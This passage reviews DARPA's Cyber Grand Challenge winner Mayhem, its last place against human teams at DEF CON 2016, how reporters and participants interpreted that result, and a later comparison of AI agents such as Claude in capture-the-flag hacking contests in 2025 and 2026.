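Reporters were much more excited about the CGC itself. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* (2016) lists 42 items published after the win by outlets including the BBC, Reuters, the Financial Times and Xinhua. The Register ran the headline "Game over, security researchers" and added that DARPA's AI bug hunters were coming for their jobs. Wired's headline was "Hackers Don't Have To Be Human Anymore", and Gizmodo called the contest a glimpse of "Our Human-Free Future".

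These were about a contest that only machines had played and made no predictions about the DEF CON final, although several appeared on the day Mayhem started playing against people. They also described the machines imprecisely. Computerworld's reporter explained that AI that learns as it goes along "was not in play", and that the programs followed preset policies for analyzing code.

On 7 August, the day the human final ended, news coverage was still about Mayhem's victory in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Morris (2016), in *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation*, reported the digital-rights group's fear that tools which write and launch their own exploits could cause a wave of attacks, because many connected devices are hard or impossible to patch. Walker, by contrast, hoped automation would finally give defenders a fair chance against attackers. Morris didn't mention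 that Mayhem was playing human teams that weekend.

The defeat seems to have attracted very little coverage. Griffin (2016) reported it on 12 August under the headline *DARPA’s king Robo-hacker “Mayhem” proves no match for humans* and wrote that Mayhem had "tanked". Ionescu (2016), reviewing the whole convention for IBM on 11 August, covered the match in two sentences, saying that Mayhem had apparently solved at least some challenges but lost to the humans. DARPA updated its press release on 7 August to confirm who had come third in the CGC, but added nothing about the human final.

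ForAllSecure's list exaggerates the imbalance. It includes reprints of the same story and a press release from the CGC's runner-up, and the company had no reason to collect reports of its own defeat. Still, the CGC probably did get more coverage, because it had a $2 million prize, live commentary, an audience of thousands and an uncertain outcome, whereas Mayhem was expected to lose at DEF CON and did. Alex Rebert of ForAllSecure told Vamosi that Mayhem's main success there was not being last all the time, which is "not something that you can put in a flashy headline".

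Griffin also quotes Walker as looking back on the match and saying the results had confirmed his expectations. That passage isn't in DARPA's release. In part of it, Walker speaks of a proof of concept for autonomous cyber defence as still to come, which would be odd after the CGC, so he may have said most of it before either contest.

### What the people involved made of it

The organisers praised Mayhem for overtaking human teams during the game, and two years later Brumley wrote that it had been "competitive". The narrow gap to 14th place partly supports that description, though an idle team would also have collected points. Brumley ran ForAllSecure and was also PPP's faculty mentor, so either result would have reflected well on him.

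His explanation of the result is that people and machines are good at different things:

- People can abstract away details, while machines are precise. His example is the exploit that PPP couldn't work out.
- People have intuition about which piece of code looks suspicious. Machines have brute force, so they can afford to try far more possibilities.
- People are creative enough to invent new classes of attack. Machines can look for the known classes in all the world's software.

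Brumley illustrates the last point with dollar figures. When the research version of Mayhem searched Debian's programs, it cost 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. A hacker called Loki, who played for the third-placed team at DEF CON, won $145,000 for three exploits at another 2016 contest. The comparison is skewed in Mayhem's favor. Loki had to break into the latest versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari, whereas Mayhem could exploit whichever Debian programs happened to be weak. The $145,000 was also prize money, not the cost of developing the exploits.

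Brumley's list helps explain why the same machine could win the CGC and come last at DEF CON. DEF CON had about a tenth as many programs, so the ability to work at scale was much less useful there.

Rebert thought the match was "not an entirely fair comparison" because of the technical problems, but then partly withdrew the objection because machines are "not very flexible". On this view, coping with the reversed traffic labels, as the human players did, was a legitimate part of the test. That seems reasonable for hacking, where documentation is often wrong, but it makes the score a poorer measure of how well Mayhem could find and exploit flaws.

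Ned Williamson thought the match gave no clear picture of Mayhem's ability, but he said that seeing an automatic CTF player led the players to ask which parts of their own work were repetitive enough to automate. He had "no doubt" that CTFs could be far more automated, but a student team playing as a hobby had neither the money nor much reason to do it, whereas the CGC had supplied both. He also expected any such machine to need human maintenance, because the techniques for exploiting flaws change every year, even though the flaws themselves had changed little in a decade.

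Fuzyll gave the most sceptical reading. An idle machine would have placed third in the CGC, which Fuzyll thought made it "pretty obvious" that the systems had a long way to go before they took anybody's job or made the world safer. That is almost a direct reply to The Register, but the calculation covers only the CGC and can't show how Mayhem compared with people. Fuzyll attributed the idle machine's result to the difficulty of the problem and the incompleteness of the real machines, not to the contest's design, and expected later systems to outscore it. DARPA never held a second CGC to test this.

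Fuzyll complained that the human final had rewarded tools over skill. In an update six days after the match, Fuzyll reported that conversations with participants supported this, and that half of one PPP player's account of winning was about the team's tools. The organisers had just announced that the 2017 final would run on a custom architecture, where existing tools wouldn't work, and Fuzyll took this as a sign that they agreed.

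They may have agreed, but the plan for a new architecture predated the match. In Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Building DEF CON CTF* (2017), the architecture's designer recalls telling the group about the idea on joining in January 2014. The CGC helped, because it let the designer leave most of the 2016 challenges to others and spend evenings on the new system.

### The one team that brought its own machine

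According to Ionescu, Walker said at the CGC's closing ceremony that he hoped people and machines would work together, as chess players do with computers. Brumley's list suggests the same thing, with a person using intuition to choose where to look and the machine doing the rest by brute force. One team in the 2016 final, Shellphish, tried a full version of this with Mechanical Phish, which had come third in the CGC. The team finished tenth of 15.

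The team that combined people with Mechanical Phish finished much closer to Mayhem than to PPP, and Vamosi wondered whether mixed teams were "that much of a game changer". The combination should have worked well, because Mechanical Phish had captured the most flags in the CGC and, according to Phrack, rivals had exploited it on fewer challenges than any other machine. It had lost its points on game strategy, which people could now take over.

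Rebert answered that when a hybrid team does well, it is hard to tell whether the people or the system is the reason. The same problem applies to a mediocre result. Shellphish's players might have come fourteenth without their machine, or seventh. To find out, the same people would have had to play the same game with and without it.

The other teams also used machines. PPP, which won, had its own analysis tools and deployed Mayhem's patches, so it was a mixed team if using a machine's work is enough to make it one.

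### AI systems against human hackers in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the machines entering CTFs were mostly agents, language models that can run commands and use tools on their own. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) covers seven contests that the company entered with its model Claude. Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports a comparison by the contest host Hack The Box. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a player's account of BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest. The closest parallel to Mayhem's entry was at Codegate in Seoul, where an "AI hacker" played in the final, as 유 reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026).

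| Contest | Task | Human help | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Human, March 2025 | 20 puzzles | A researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, then left it alone | Solved 19; 30th of 161 teams | Anthropic |
| Western US student defence regional, March 2025 | Protect a network from human attackers for 16 hours | Staff supplied tools; Claude had no physical devices to protect | 6th of 9 | Anthropic |
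| DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Very hard puzzles | Staff ran Claude | Solved none | Anthropic |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 36 puzzles | People and AI played together | Best AI-assisted team solved 32, best human-only team 36 | Pogorelec |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | Easy to medium puzzles | People built the agent systems | Top ten teams fully automated; 16 teams solved everything | Include Security |
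| Codegate final, July 2026 | Two-day final | The AI had its own entry | 18th in the general division | 유 |

AI helped human players in the 2025 DEF CON final. The team Blue Water won LiveCTF, a side tournament of one-on-one races, with about ten agents apparently assisting its human player. SRLabs reports that the agents solved three challenges in the five matches it took to win. Organisers design these challenges for a top player to solve in under an hour. In the rest of the final, language models gave major help with only two challenges, according to Include Security. Blue Water came second overall. Georgia Tech announced that the team won the 2026 final with 578,103 points, but the score doesn't measure how much agents contributed.

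Agents have overcome Mayhem's restriction to flaws that its programmers had specified. Include Security's player gave Claude a one-line prompt, and it solved cryptography puzzles and exploited compiled programs in difficult challenges. The subscription cost $100 a month, which removes the obstacle that Williamson had described. Fuzyll's fear about tools also came true at BSidesSF, where the fastest team wins a tie and the contest had become a competition of infrastructure. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* banned language models from that contest because they were too good.

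Flexibility improved less evenly. In the student defence contest, anyone who logged on to one server saw an aquarium animated in text characters. A person would have ignored the animation, but it filled Claude's working memory each time, and Claude lost track of its task.

The best human-only teams also stayed closer to their AI-assisted rivals than average teams did. At NeuroGrid, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate across the whole field, but at 1.69 times among the top 5%. In a 2026 contest by the same host, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Agents may have helped those teams, or strong teams may adopt agents first, which is Rebert's problem again.

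These limits may already be out of date. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test had no human opponents, so it doesn't measure the gap between machines and human teams. The 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge doesn't measure it either. Automated systems in that final found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% of those they found.

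Mayhem's 15th place is also hard to compare with the newer rankings. Mayhem played a game of attack and defence against elite teams, while most of the later contests were sets of puzzles, often open to anyone. The human teams have changed too. According to 유, the way teams combined several AI models was decisive at Codegate, so the AI hacker that came 18th there was competing against people who also had AI.
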